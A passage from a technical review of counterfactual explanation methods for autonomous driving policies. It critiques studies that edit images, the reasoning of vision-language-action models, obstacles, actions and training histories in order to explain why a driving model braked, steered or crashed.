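where L measures how far the decision is from the target and ° marks the values for the original photograph. The absolute differences keep the edits sparse, as in Wachter and colleagues' recommended measure. A user can also restrict the search to one object, or to positions only.

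Zemni and colleagues applied both methods to a classifier that judges from one photograph whether a car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. For "forward" and "stop", OCTET changed the distance to the car in front, or the brake lights when it could change only appearance. In one scene, the classifier did not choose "stop" although the car in front seemed to be braking. When the researchers restricted the search to blobs that were not yet visible, OCTET added another vehicle with its brake lights on, and the decision changed to "stop". The researchers had not expected this and suggested investigating it further.

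A counterfactual differs from the photograph partly because of the edit and partly because inversion reconstructs the photograph imperfectly. OCTET reduces the second difference by keeping the classifier's internal signals for the reconstruction close to those for the photograph. An auditor should still run the model on the reconstruction and compare the counterfactual with it rather than with the photograph.

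In Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, some of the researchers behind the policy-distillation method described earlier let the model's own gradients choose where to edit. A technique called Grad-CAM uses the gradients to give each pixel x an importance s, and a generator learns to change the decision while paying a penalty of

|x − x′| × (1 − s)

summed over all pixels. Changes to unimportant regions are therefore expensive. The decision model was a classifier that chooses between "go" and "stop". SAFE changed its decision in 94% of cases, compared with 55% and 56% for two similar generators without the importance map.

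In one SAFE example, the edit that changed the decision from "stop" to "go" faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The decision may have depended on any of these. The SAFE paper also cites the fact that edits were concentrated on important regions as evidence that the classifier had learned to use relevant features. But the penalty discourages edits anywhere else, so this adds little to what the importance map had already shown.

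As used here, all three methods need white-box access. They explained classifiers that take a single photograph as input and do not plan a path or use the car's past motion.

### Whether the path follows the written reasons

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and text and produces written reasoning and a driving path. It might write "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then plan a path that slows down. The sentence explains the path only if the path depends on what the sentence says and the pedestrian is a cause of the braking. A passenger or regulator could easily take it as the explanation without knowing whether both conditions hold.

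In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four VLAs at the Korean university KAIST, using 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds per test. In the first part, they left the images unchanged and edited the reasoning a model had just written, then let the model plan its path from the edited text. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they pasted in a sentence from another scene, had a language model rewrite it, or negated it with a fixed template.

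A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit. The table gives the result in metres, with each effect measured as the average distance between corresponding points on the paths before and after each change. For comparison, the last column shows how far each model's path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

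| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
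| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to removing the text than to changing its content. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that reacted clearly to all three changes of decision, but the largest effect was only 19.46% of that of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

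That conclusion is fair for AutoVLA and ORION but less certain for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, so a fifth of its effect can still be large. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 m more than the paraphrases did, which would be over half a typical lane's width if the movement were sideways. Subtracting distances can also understate an effect. Suppose rewording alone moves a path by 1 m, and the change of meaning moves it by another 1 m at right angles to that. The total shift is 1.41 m, so subtraction attributes only 0.41 m to the change of meaning.

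The researchers then took unedited outputs in which a model had committed to going left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

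The Alpamayo models' statements predicted which side the car would move to about as well as a coin toss. Some of the mismatches may come from the measurement. Alpamayo-1.5's statements often describe a "nudge" left or right around an obstacle, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart at the median, which suggests many were turns. A fairer test would measure movement relative to the lane.

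AutoVLA's statements usually matched its path, but changing their content barely changed the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the statement and the turn. The statement would then describe the path correctly without having caused it. In Alpamayo-1.5, editing the text did change the path, but the stated direction was a poor guide to where the car went. An auditor who checks only whether the words match the driving will therefore learn little about why the car drove that way.

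### Erasing what the model names

An auditor can edit the images to test the other half of the claim, that the named object is a cause. If a VLA's written explanation for slowing is a pedestrian, the auditor can erase the pedestrian and run the model again. Removing objects as a test is older than VLAs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes work in which removing some objects from a scene changed the decision from "stop" to "go". VLAs also produce a new written explanation for the edited scene, so the auditor can compare how the text and the path change. If both change as expected, the original explanation gains support. If only the text changes, the model has detected that the object is missing, but its driving may never have depended on that object.

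Manalu and colleagues did this for the objects that three of the VLAs named as reasons. A detector located each object, a segmentation model outlined it in every frame and camera view where it appeared, and people corrected the outlines. An image editor then filled in the background. This produced edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, but the planned path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. After the image was edited, its reasoning was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was almost the same. The researchers describe such cases but do not report how often they occurred.

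Erasing the object is still a better check than reading the reasoning, and it needs only query access. But it tests only the stated reasons. If the path depended on a parked van missing from the model's reasoning, erasing the pedestrian would not reveal the van's effect. The check also works only when the stated reason is a single object that an editor can remove, so it cannot test reasons such as rain or a bend in the road.

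### Erasing everything in turn

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased every detected object, one at a time, to avoid relying on the model's own account, a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They took one front-camera photograph from each of 210 scenes in the nuScenes dataset, choosing the moment with the most objects in view, and produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. Alpamayo 1, the driving model they tested, generates several possible paths for each input, so they averaged these and measured how far the average path moved after each removal.

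The results by object type look fairly sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m on average, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 m and a green one by 0.23 m, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. But removing a fire hydrant moved the path by 0.54 m, more than removing a truck, though there were only 17 hydrants.

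The results for individual objects are much less reliable. The researchers ranked the objects in each scene by influence and repeated the whole test with three random seeds. Only 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. The rankings still contain some information, since with about 14 objects per scene, an object would stay in the top three by chance 21% of the time for one further run and 5% of the time for two. But an auditor who used one run to identify the object that most influenced the car would often have gotten a different answer from another run.

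Panda and colleagues interpret this instability as a sign that the model rarely bases its path on a single object. That may be partly true, because they chose crowded scenes where a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights may all be reasons to stop, and erasing one leaves the others in place. But random variation between the sampled paths would produce the same instability. The study does not report how far the path moves between two runs on the unedited photograph with different seeds, which would show the size of this variation.

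Some of its other findings could also be due to chance. In 148 of the 210 scenes, the most influential object's influence was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, which the researchers take as evidence that a scene often has one dominant influence. The average for these top objects was 2.43 standard deviations, but if influence followed an exponential distribution, the largest of 14 values would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model may be taking in the scene as a whole instead of tracking the most safety-critical road user, but random shifts in the path would also bring it closer about half the time.

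In one of the stranger cases, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. In another, a tennis racket ranked first in its scene. Because the rankings are so unstable, an auditor would need to repeat each test many times before calling either result a fault. Panda and colleagues also used unusual test conditions, blanking every camera except the front one and supplying a single still image, whereas the Alpamayo models in the KAIST study use four camera views. Blanking all the cameras moved those models' paths by more than 3 m, so blanking most of them may already have changed how Alpamayo 1 drives.

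### Following an edit through the model

White-box access should make it possible to find out how an edit changes the path. Panda and colleagues compared the model's internal signals for each original and edited image, layer by layer, from the vision network through the language model to the part that generates the path. They sorted the edits into four groups by whether the signal passed to the path generator changed by more than the median, and whether the path's error did. In 16.9% of cases, the error changed a lot but the signal barely changed, and they conclude that some of the edit's influence affects the path by another route.

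Splitting two measures at their medians nearly always fills all four groups. Even random data would put 25% in each. Here the two measures agreed for 66% of the edits, so they are related, but the existence of a group where they disagree needs no special explanation. The trace also has a problem at its very start, in the vision network. The researchers measured change as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which cannot be negative, but they report negative values of around one ten-millionth at the place where the object had been. This looks like rounding error. If so, they found no change where erasing an object should have the most direct effect, and they may have measured the wrong part of the signal.

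Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a simpler planner to study. It receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the best score. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the planner's internal state as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once (here, at most 24 of 384). This is meant to make each feature correspond to something recognisable, such as a red light.

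The researchers started from 1,000 scenes. A vision-language model suggested a usable edit for 615 of them, and an image editor made the edit. The main analysis used 193 scenes in which a green light turned red, 95 in which a red light turned green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, changing the light from green to red changed the driving model's output from a path straight ahead to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

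The researchers then asked whether the features that reacted to an edit also controlled braking. They measured how much each feature changed when, for instance, a light turned red. They also raised the same feature by hand, without editing the image, and measured the change in braking. The two results agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.17, so one measurement accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate and acknowledge that some features respond to an edit without affecting braking as expected. For an auditor, the planner stopping when the light turned red is much stronger evidence than the activity of any internal feature.

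### A motion history that does not match the picture

In all three 2026 studies, the researchers edited the images but not the record of the car's own motion. Suppose a car has slowed from 10 m/s to 6 m/s over the last 1.6 seconds because of a pedestrian, and an auditor erases the pedestrian from every frame. The model then receives images of an empty road with a record of steady braking, and it may well continue to brake. The auditor could then conclude that the pedestrian had little to do with the braking.

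An invented planner shows how large the error can be. At each step it plans to brake at

0.8 × present deceleration + 0.5 m/s² if a pedestrian is visible

While the pedestrian stays in view, the braking settles at 2.5 m/s², since 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Erasing the pedestrian from the images lowers the planned braking to 2.0 m/s², so the pedestrian appears to cause a fifth of it. If the pedestrian had never been there, the car would not have been braking at all. The edit correctly measures how much seeing the pedestrian adds when the car is already braking, but an investigator asking why the car slowed down wants to explain the whole 2.5 m/s². Much of the cause lies in earlier frames, as it did for the braking rule with a memory of its last action.

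Real planners do rely on records of the car's past motion. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that received only this history did well in open-loop tests. They also ran their own planner on 9,000 images, combining each with all three instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady 5.96 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and motion history, without the image. These shares depend on which histories and instructions the researchers chose, and they describe the internal features rather than the planned path. They still suggest that editing only the image leaves much of what the planner uses unchanged.

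Some edits fit the recorded motion better than others. A traffic light can turn red in front of a moving car, or green in front of a waiting one, so changing its colour in the latest frame requires no change to the history. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van also fits with a car that has not yet slowed. It is harder to erase something the car has been reacting to for several seconds, as researchers do when they erase the objects that a VLA gives as its reasons.

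The simplest remedy is to go back to a frame before the car began to react, and erase the object there. Another is to test all four combinations of edited and original images with edited and original histories. For the invented planner these give:

| | Recorded history of braking | History of steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible | 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Pedestrian erased | 2.0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

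The table shows that the planner depends heavily on its own past braking, which would not have been clear from the image edit alone. The table does not show what started that braking, so the auditor still needs the earlier frame.

Replacing the history creates another mismatch, between the new history and the camera's viewpoint in the past frames. Zhang and colleagues describe a car's actions by its position and heading in each frame, because a car that drives differently also films the road from different places. In the example, the braking car covers 12.8 m in 1.6 seconds. At a steady 10 m/s it would have covered 16 m, so its camera would be 3.2 m further along the road by the last frame. A consistent edit therefore has to erase the pedestrian and redraw every past frame from a new viewpoint.

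### Telling a reaction to the object from a reaction to the edit

Even when an edit is well chosen, the editor may erase a car but leave its shadow, its reflection or the red glow of its tail lights on the road. It may also make unrequested changes. In one failure that Gagvani and colleagues show, the editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars. If the planner had braked, the other changes might have been the reason, rather than the stop sign.

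Manalu and colleagues checked the quality of their edits most carefully. Five people rated 100 clips each from three editing methods, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first judged how realistic the edited frame looked without seeing the original, then compared the two for how well the object had been removed, whether effects such as shadows remained, and whether the rest of the scene was damaged. The best method, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, and its lead was largest for leftover effects. The researchers used it for all their edits, then discarded scenes in which the object, its effects or a substantial flaw remained visible.

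These checks exclude obvious failures, but a driving model might react to things they do not cover. ObjectClear edits each frame separately, so small differences in how it fills them could make the background flicker, and a model that compares frames might register the flicker as movement. None of the four questions covered consistency between frames or between cameras. More fundamentally, the ratings measure what people notice. People barely see adversarial perturbations that can change a model's output, so a high realism score does not rule out a reaction to the edit.

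Panda and colleagues argue that their fillings are photorealistic, so the path changes because of the missing object and not because of rendering flaws. They report no test of this. A test would be useful because the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential only 13,932. They interpret this to mean that larger objects matter more to the model, and a nearby bus surely does matter more than a distant one. But erasing a larger object also repaints more of the picture, and their data cannot separate the two effects.

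The KAIST study controlled for the effect of editing text by including a paraphrase, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. None of the three studies had a similar control for image edits. One option would be to have the same editor repaint a patch of empty road of the same size and shape as the pedestrian, at a similar place in the picture. If this moves the path about as much as erasing the pedestrian does, the erasure is not evidence that the model was reacting to the pedestrian. An auditor could also erase the pedestrian and then paint a similar one back in. The path should return roughly to the original if the model was reacting to the pedestrian, but probably not if it was reacting to signs of editing.

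Using a second editor also helps, because different editors leave different traces. Panda and colleagues maintain an alternative editing process built from open-source tools but do not report whether it gives the same results. Each comparison also needs several seeds so the auditor can measure how much the path varies on identical input.

The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Erasing a pedestrian ahead should make a car brake less. The distance measures in the KAIST study and in Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis give the same score to a path that speeds up and to one that slows down by a similar amount, so harder braking on the empty road would count as evidence that the pedestrian mattered. A series of edits would be stronger evidence still. If an auditor moves the pedestrian away from the lane in half-metre steps and the braking eases a little each time, an editing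 flaw is an unlikely explanation, because every picture in the series contains such a flaw. OCTET can move objects, so it could in principle produce such a series, which would also show how far away the pedestrian has to be before the car stops braking.

An edit that barely changes the plan also needs a control. In one scene that Gagvani and colleagues list among their editing failures, the editor added a clearly visible stop sign, but the planned path barely shortened. Such cases led them to concentrate on edits that should make the car stop, where they found the strongest link between image and behaviour. That is a reasonable choice for studying internal features, but a planner that nearly ignores a clear stop sign may be the most important result for an auditor, and discarding it would make the planner look more responsive than it is. Before calling it a fault, the auditor would need to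 check whether the planner stops for real stop signs photographed in similar places. If it does, the edit probably caused the weak response.

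## Changed scenes and actions rerun in simulation

The driving models in the last section each produced a plan for an edited image, but nobody tested what would have happened if the car had followed it. An auditor investigating a crash also needs to know this, which requires running the policy in a closed loop from the changed starting point, usually in a simulator, and comparing the whole drive with the original.

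### Why a changed decision may not change the drive

A recorded car mostly keeps doing what it was doing, so its recent speed and steering predict much of its motion over the next few seconds. A policy that relies on them can score well on open-loop tests and still drive badly, as the *Grand Theft Auto V* policies that received past positions did.

Tests of a single counterfactual decision have a similar weakness. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) compared trained policies with copies that had missed part of their training. In Taxi, the grid world described earlier, one copy preferred an illegal pick-up in a state that was not on its route, so it drove exactly like the original. In MountainCar, where a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, the copies chose the same first action as the original, but their later routes diverged and they entered a penalty zone twice. Testing only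 those decisions would have wrongly suggested a difference in Taxi and none in MountainCar.

### Which obstacles a crash needs

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) study a car steered by a neural network along a track with fixed obstacles. They distinguish between reproducing a crash and avoiding it, two aims that need different explanations.

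Let V be the set of all obstacles on the track, and let C(S) be 1 if the car still has the same crash when only the obstacles in S are present. Then a set S is

- a sufficient explanation if C(S) = 1, and C(T) = 0 for every smaller set T inside S
- a necessary explanation if C(V without S) = 0, and C(V without T) = 1 for every smaller set T inside S.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they are a necessary explanation. The same definitions apply to the earlier policy that brakes if the gap is too short or the brake lights ahead are on. Either reason is a sufficient explanation, and the necessary explanation contains both.

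"Necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings here than usual. A crash can have several necessary explanations, so there may be other ways to avoid it. Removing obstacle 6 would also have worked. A sufficient set of obstacles is tested only on an otherwise empty track, and adding another obstacle might make the car steer away before it reaches the set. The definitions also count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle, so the explanation still holds if the car misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 2. An auditor would want a stricter test that requires no crash at all.

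Checking every set of obstacles takes too many simulations, so the researchers search for a necessary explanation in four steps:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles from the original scene, 50 times, and rerun the policy each time.
2. Keep the smallest groups whose removal changed the outcome. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group that contains it.
3. Remove obstacles in order of their score until the outcome changes.
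4. Test smaller sets within the removed group to eliminate obstacles that made no difference.

The experiments used 12 track designs in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed one. Each design had 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes. The search could remove any obstacle except the one the car hit. It needed 22% to 78% fewer simulations than trying all sets of obstacles in order of size in LiteRacer, but only 5% to 28% fewer in MetaDrive. In the hardest setting, it still needed 2,305 simulations on average, compared with 3,169 for trying sets in order of size. With 18 removable obstacles, there are 987 sets of up to three and another 3,060 sets of four, so the number of simulations rises steeply when a crash has many contributing causes.

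Trying the sets in order of size also guarantees finding the smallest necessary explanation. The faster search guarantees only that its answer contains nothing unnecessary, and a smaller set might exist among the obstacles it did not remove. The comparison of running times doesn't show how often the faster search misses a smaller set.

### Repairing a failed test

A necessary explanation identifies obstacles but not where they should have been. To get a counterfactual scene, Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to move the obstacles in them at random. They keep the closest scene in which the car avoids the original crash.

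Their main comparison is with DeCaF, a tool for debugging cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) introduces the tool, which changes the signals a system receives over time. In one example, an automatic transmission modeled in the simulation software Simulink fails a test because the engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute. The throttle signal consists of seven values and the brake signal of three, each held for part of the test. DeCaF finds that changing two throttle values and one brake value keeps the engine below the limit.

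To do this, it runs many tests, trains a model to predict which inputs pass, and uses the model to look for a passing input near the failed one. It then checks the candidate in the simulator. Finally, it fits a rule, such as "the throttle stays at or below 54.5 for the first 7.14 seconds", to the successful repairs.

Ghazal and colleagues tested DeCaF on the transmission, an adaptive cruise control and a line of five cars following one another. These have conventional controllers, not learned policies. The best version, which looks up the nearest passing tests, repaired 82% of 402 failures on average. But the changes to the inputs were needed in only 55% of its repairs, on average. The researchers measured this by restoring one input signal at a time to its original values and checking whether the failure came back. For the line of cars, the figure was 13%. The cruise control scored 100%,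 but its example has only one input, the acceleration of the car ahead, so restoring that input recreates the failed test and guarantees a perfect score.

Following the rules also doesn't guarantee success, since about 29% of new inputs that obeyed a rule from this version still failed. In the cruise-control example, the rule is that the car ahead must not slow at more than 0.5 m/s² in the first five seconds. That would have kept the distance safe, but it describes what another driver should have done. An auditor might equally conclude that the cruise control should cope with harder braking.

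Yaacov and colleagues compared their method with DeCaF and random search, giving each the same number of simulations, from 100 to 400. In LiteRacer, with 400 simulations, their method and random search always found a scene without the original crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method succeeded every time, but theirs succeeded most often. The table averages the published distances between the original and changed scenes over all track designs and obstacle counts. It includes only crashes for which all three methods succeeded.

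| Simulator | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| MetaDrive | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

With 19 obstacles and smaller budgets, DeCaF's scenes were about as close as theirs, and its lead grew as the budget increased. Part of that lead may come from moving fewer obstacles. Moving 18 obstacles by 0.1 each gives a distance of 0.42, whereas moving only two gives 0.14. Comparing DeCaF with a search that moves two or three randomly chosen obstacles would show how much the causal analysis adds. DeCaF is also at a disadvantage here, because 400 runs are few for learning how nearly 40 obstacle coordinates affect a crash.

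### Changing what other drivers do

Because other vehicles move, an auditor may want to change another driver's behaviour rather than an obstacle's position. Hart and Knoll (2020) did this in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* to decide whether a learned policy was safe enough to use. The policy had to merge onto a motorway in the simulator BARK. On its own, it reached its goal in 32% of episodes and collided in 48%.

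Before letting the learned policy drive, one method simulates the next second several times. In each simulation, one nearby vehicle slows down at 2 m/s², keeps its speed or speeds up at 2 m/s², without reacting to its surroundings. If the share of simulations with a collision is above a chosen limit, a conventional controller takes over. With the limit set to zero, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes with no collisions.

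This is a large improvement, but the policy and the conventional controller achieved it together, and the paper does not report how well that controller performs alone. Seeing no collisions in 250 episodes is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%. The simulated surprises are mild as well, since an acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a vehicle only 1 m in one second from where it would have been at a steady speed.

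As a by-product, Hart and Knoll measured how much each vehicle's motion changed when another vehicle behaved differently, which may be more useful to an auditor. Vehicles controlled by a standard car-following rule responded only to the vehicle in front, so the measurement recovered a known dependence. The learned policy responded to every vehicle around it. The measurement doesn't show that each response was sensible, but it is based on simulated driving rather than a single planned path.

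*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CEMA, a method that uses simulated alternatives to rank the causes of an action. Suppose a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down. CEMA returns to a moment before the lane change and simulates what follows 100 times, sampling possible destinations and paths for the other vehicles. The car changes lanes in only some of these runs, and CEMA fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower" or "vehicle 1 turns right". It treats features with large weights as causes. To find the purpose of the action, CEMA compares the average rewards in runs with and without it. In this example, the lane change shortened the journey, and the main cause was that the other vehicle was slower.

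CEMA's results agreed with expert explanations in all four test scenarios. The experts knew how the planner worked because they had designed it, but four scenarios is a small sample. The rankings changed little when CEMA used fewer simulations or less accurate predictions of the other vehicles.

Some of this stability deserves caution. In one test with 20 vehicles, the regression had 180 features. If CEMA ran its usual 100 simulations, there were more features than runs, so many different sets of weights could fit the data. CEMA also ranks features by how closely they are associated with the action, not by changing one feature while holding the others fixed. If a vehicle slows down whenever it is about to turn right, an auditor cannot tell from the regression which of the two the planner responded to. The auditor could check by simulating a vehicle that slows down and then drives straight.

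The planner in these tests, IGP2, searches through possible manoeuvres using predictions of the other vehicles, so it is not a learned policy either. CEMA's simulations use the same kind of predictions. For a learned policy, the auditor would have to supply a traffic model. CEMA also omits the abduction step described earlier, because it samples new futures instead of inferring the hidden conditions from what happened next. It therefore shows what tends to make the planner change lanes from that position, which may not be what made it change lanes on that occasion.

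### Changing the actions

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) argues for changing past actions instead of the final situation. For example, a car that crashed might have been safe in the left lane, but it could not have got there if another vehicle occupied that lane. Any alternative found by changing past actions can be reached, because the simulator gets there one action at a time.

ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a different sequence that avoids it when everything outside the car's control stays the same. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly and leave earlier actions alone. It also reruns each sequence under other conditions, such as different behaviour by other vehicles, and favours those that usually still avoid the failure. An evolutionary algorithm combines and alters the best candidates over several rounds. It returns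 a set of solutions, each better than the others in some respect.

In a highway simulator, a trained policy crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. The ACTER method found alternative actions for 89% of the crashes, usually by changing one or two of the last five actions. These alternatives avoided a collision in 85% of reruns with different traffic. Simpler methods, which picked one action that seemed important and tried random replacements for it, found alternatives for 15% to 53% of the crashes.

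The search considers only a few hundred sequences per crash. With five possible actions at each of five steps, there are 3,125 sequences, so an auditor could test them all. That would show whether the remaining 11% of crashes were avoidable within those five steps, and the smallest change that would have avoided each of the others. The definition of success is also lenient, because it requires only that the car has not crashed by the end of the five steps. An action that delays a crash by one step would therefore pass. Extra room similarly delayed braking by only one step in the earlier calculation.

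In a second simulator, a policy waters a tomato plant and decides when to harvest it. For each of the 62 failures, ACTER found a sequence of actions that would have saved the plant, often by harvesting sooner. But the reported probability that these sequences would work in other weather is zero, for ACTER and for every method it was compared with. Taken at face value, the results show only how to save a plant in the particular weather it had. Gajcin and Dusparic nevertheless describe ACTER as the most robust method in both simulators.

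Many actions are quantities rather than choices from a short list. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for alternative doses of insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. They use the UVA/PADOVA simulator, which models how insulin and food affect blood glucose. A policy chooses a dose every three minutes, and its reward is highest while glucose is between 90 and 140 mg/dL. Given an hour of recorded doses, the method seeks doses that earn a higher total reward while staying close to the originals. It measures the distance between two sequences as

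D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where a is an original dose, a′ its replacement and δ a small number that prevents division by zero. It then trains a new policy to maximise the expected value of

G − λ · D

where G is the total reward and λ sets how much a departure from the original doses costs. In one example, the reward rises from 12.8 to 13.7 with a distance of 1.13. A user can also require a fixed dose in certain states, such as 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

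As with the gap and closing speed, the choice of distance affects the explanation. If δ is negligible, raising a dose from 0.01 to 0.03 units gives a distance of 2, while raising one from 1 to 2 units gives a distance of 1. The method therefore tends to alter large doses, even though an extra unit affects the patient far more than an extra 0.02 units.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues reran the policy that had produced the recordings. They counted their method as better when its gain in reward, relative to the rerun's, outweighed any additional distance. This happened in 67% of tests with one simulated patient and 86% with several. When they required the new policy to follow the old one at low glucose, the figures fell to 0% and 41%.

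The recorded reward is easy to beat, however. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, rerunning the original policy up to ten times per recording beat the recorded reward in 61% of single-environment tests, and the new policy beat it in 81%. A higher reward over one hour may also mislead, because insulin acts for longer than that. An alternative dose could look better at the end of the hour but cause dangerously low glucose later.

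### How to avoid a crash and why the policy acted

Once a failure has been recorded, ACTER doesn't need to run the policy again, because it changes the actions and observes the result in the simulator. The explanation would be identical if a person had pressed the same buttons. The same is true of the alternative doses, except in the version that follows the old policy in some states. Suppose two policies fail to brake in the same surroundings after taking the same actions, one because it did not detect a cyclist and the other because it relies on a shortcut. The advice in both cases would be to brake half a second earlier.

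That advice can still help an inquiry. If no sequence of actions would have prevented the crash, the reasons behind the last few decisions are less important, and the auditor should look further back. If a small change to the actions would have prevented it, the auditor knows which decision to examine, but still has to return to the policy's inputs to find out why the policy made that decision.

Yaacov and colleagues rerun the policy with each changed set of obstacles, so the result depends on the track and the car as well as on how the policy drives. If removing an obstacle prevents a crash, the policy may have reacted badly to the obstacle, or it may have driven well in both runs and had more space in one.

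### Removing bad experiences from training

Irfan and colleagues ask a different question, which is what a policy had to experience in training to prefer one action over another. Their driving policy is a table. For every combination of seven coarse features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to an object, it stores a value for each of nine actions and picks the highest. After each action in training, Q-learning updates the stored value Q:

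Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the update, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Because the researchers logged every update, they could replay training exactly. The policy learned in six stages in CARLA, and each replay altered one stage. In one replay they skipped every "bad experience", such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to give way to a pedestrian. In another they kept these experiences but cancelled the penalties. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal.

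| Training stage | Original policy | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, cancelling the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. A policy trained on experiences of driving off the road without a penalty may learn to favor doing so.

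The fall from 33 to 0 may partly reflect how many updates were removed, since the bad experiences made up 22% of all updates in that stage. Removing the same number of ordinary updates might also have damaged the policy. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also trained each stage only once, and a replay cannot show how the policy would have explored under different penalties.

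They then looked for the training experiences behind particular decisions. In one state near a junction, the policy steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight on from that state had taken the car off the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. With that update, the value of steering left and braking is 6.14 higher than that of driving straight on. Without the update, it is 1.49 lower. If the update stays but its penalty is cancelled, it is 0.48 higher. The penalty accounts for about three quarters of the update's effect on the gap between the two actions.

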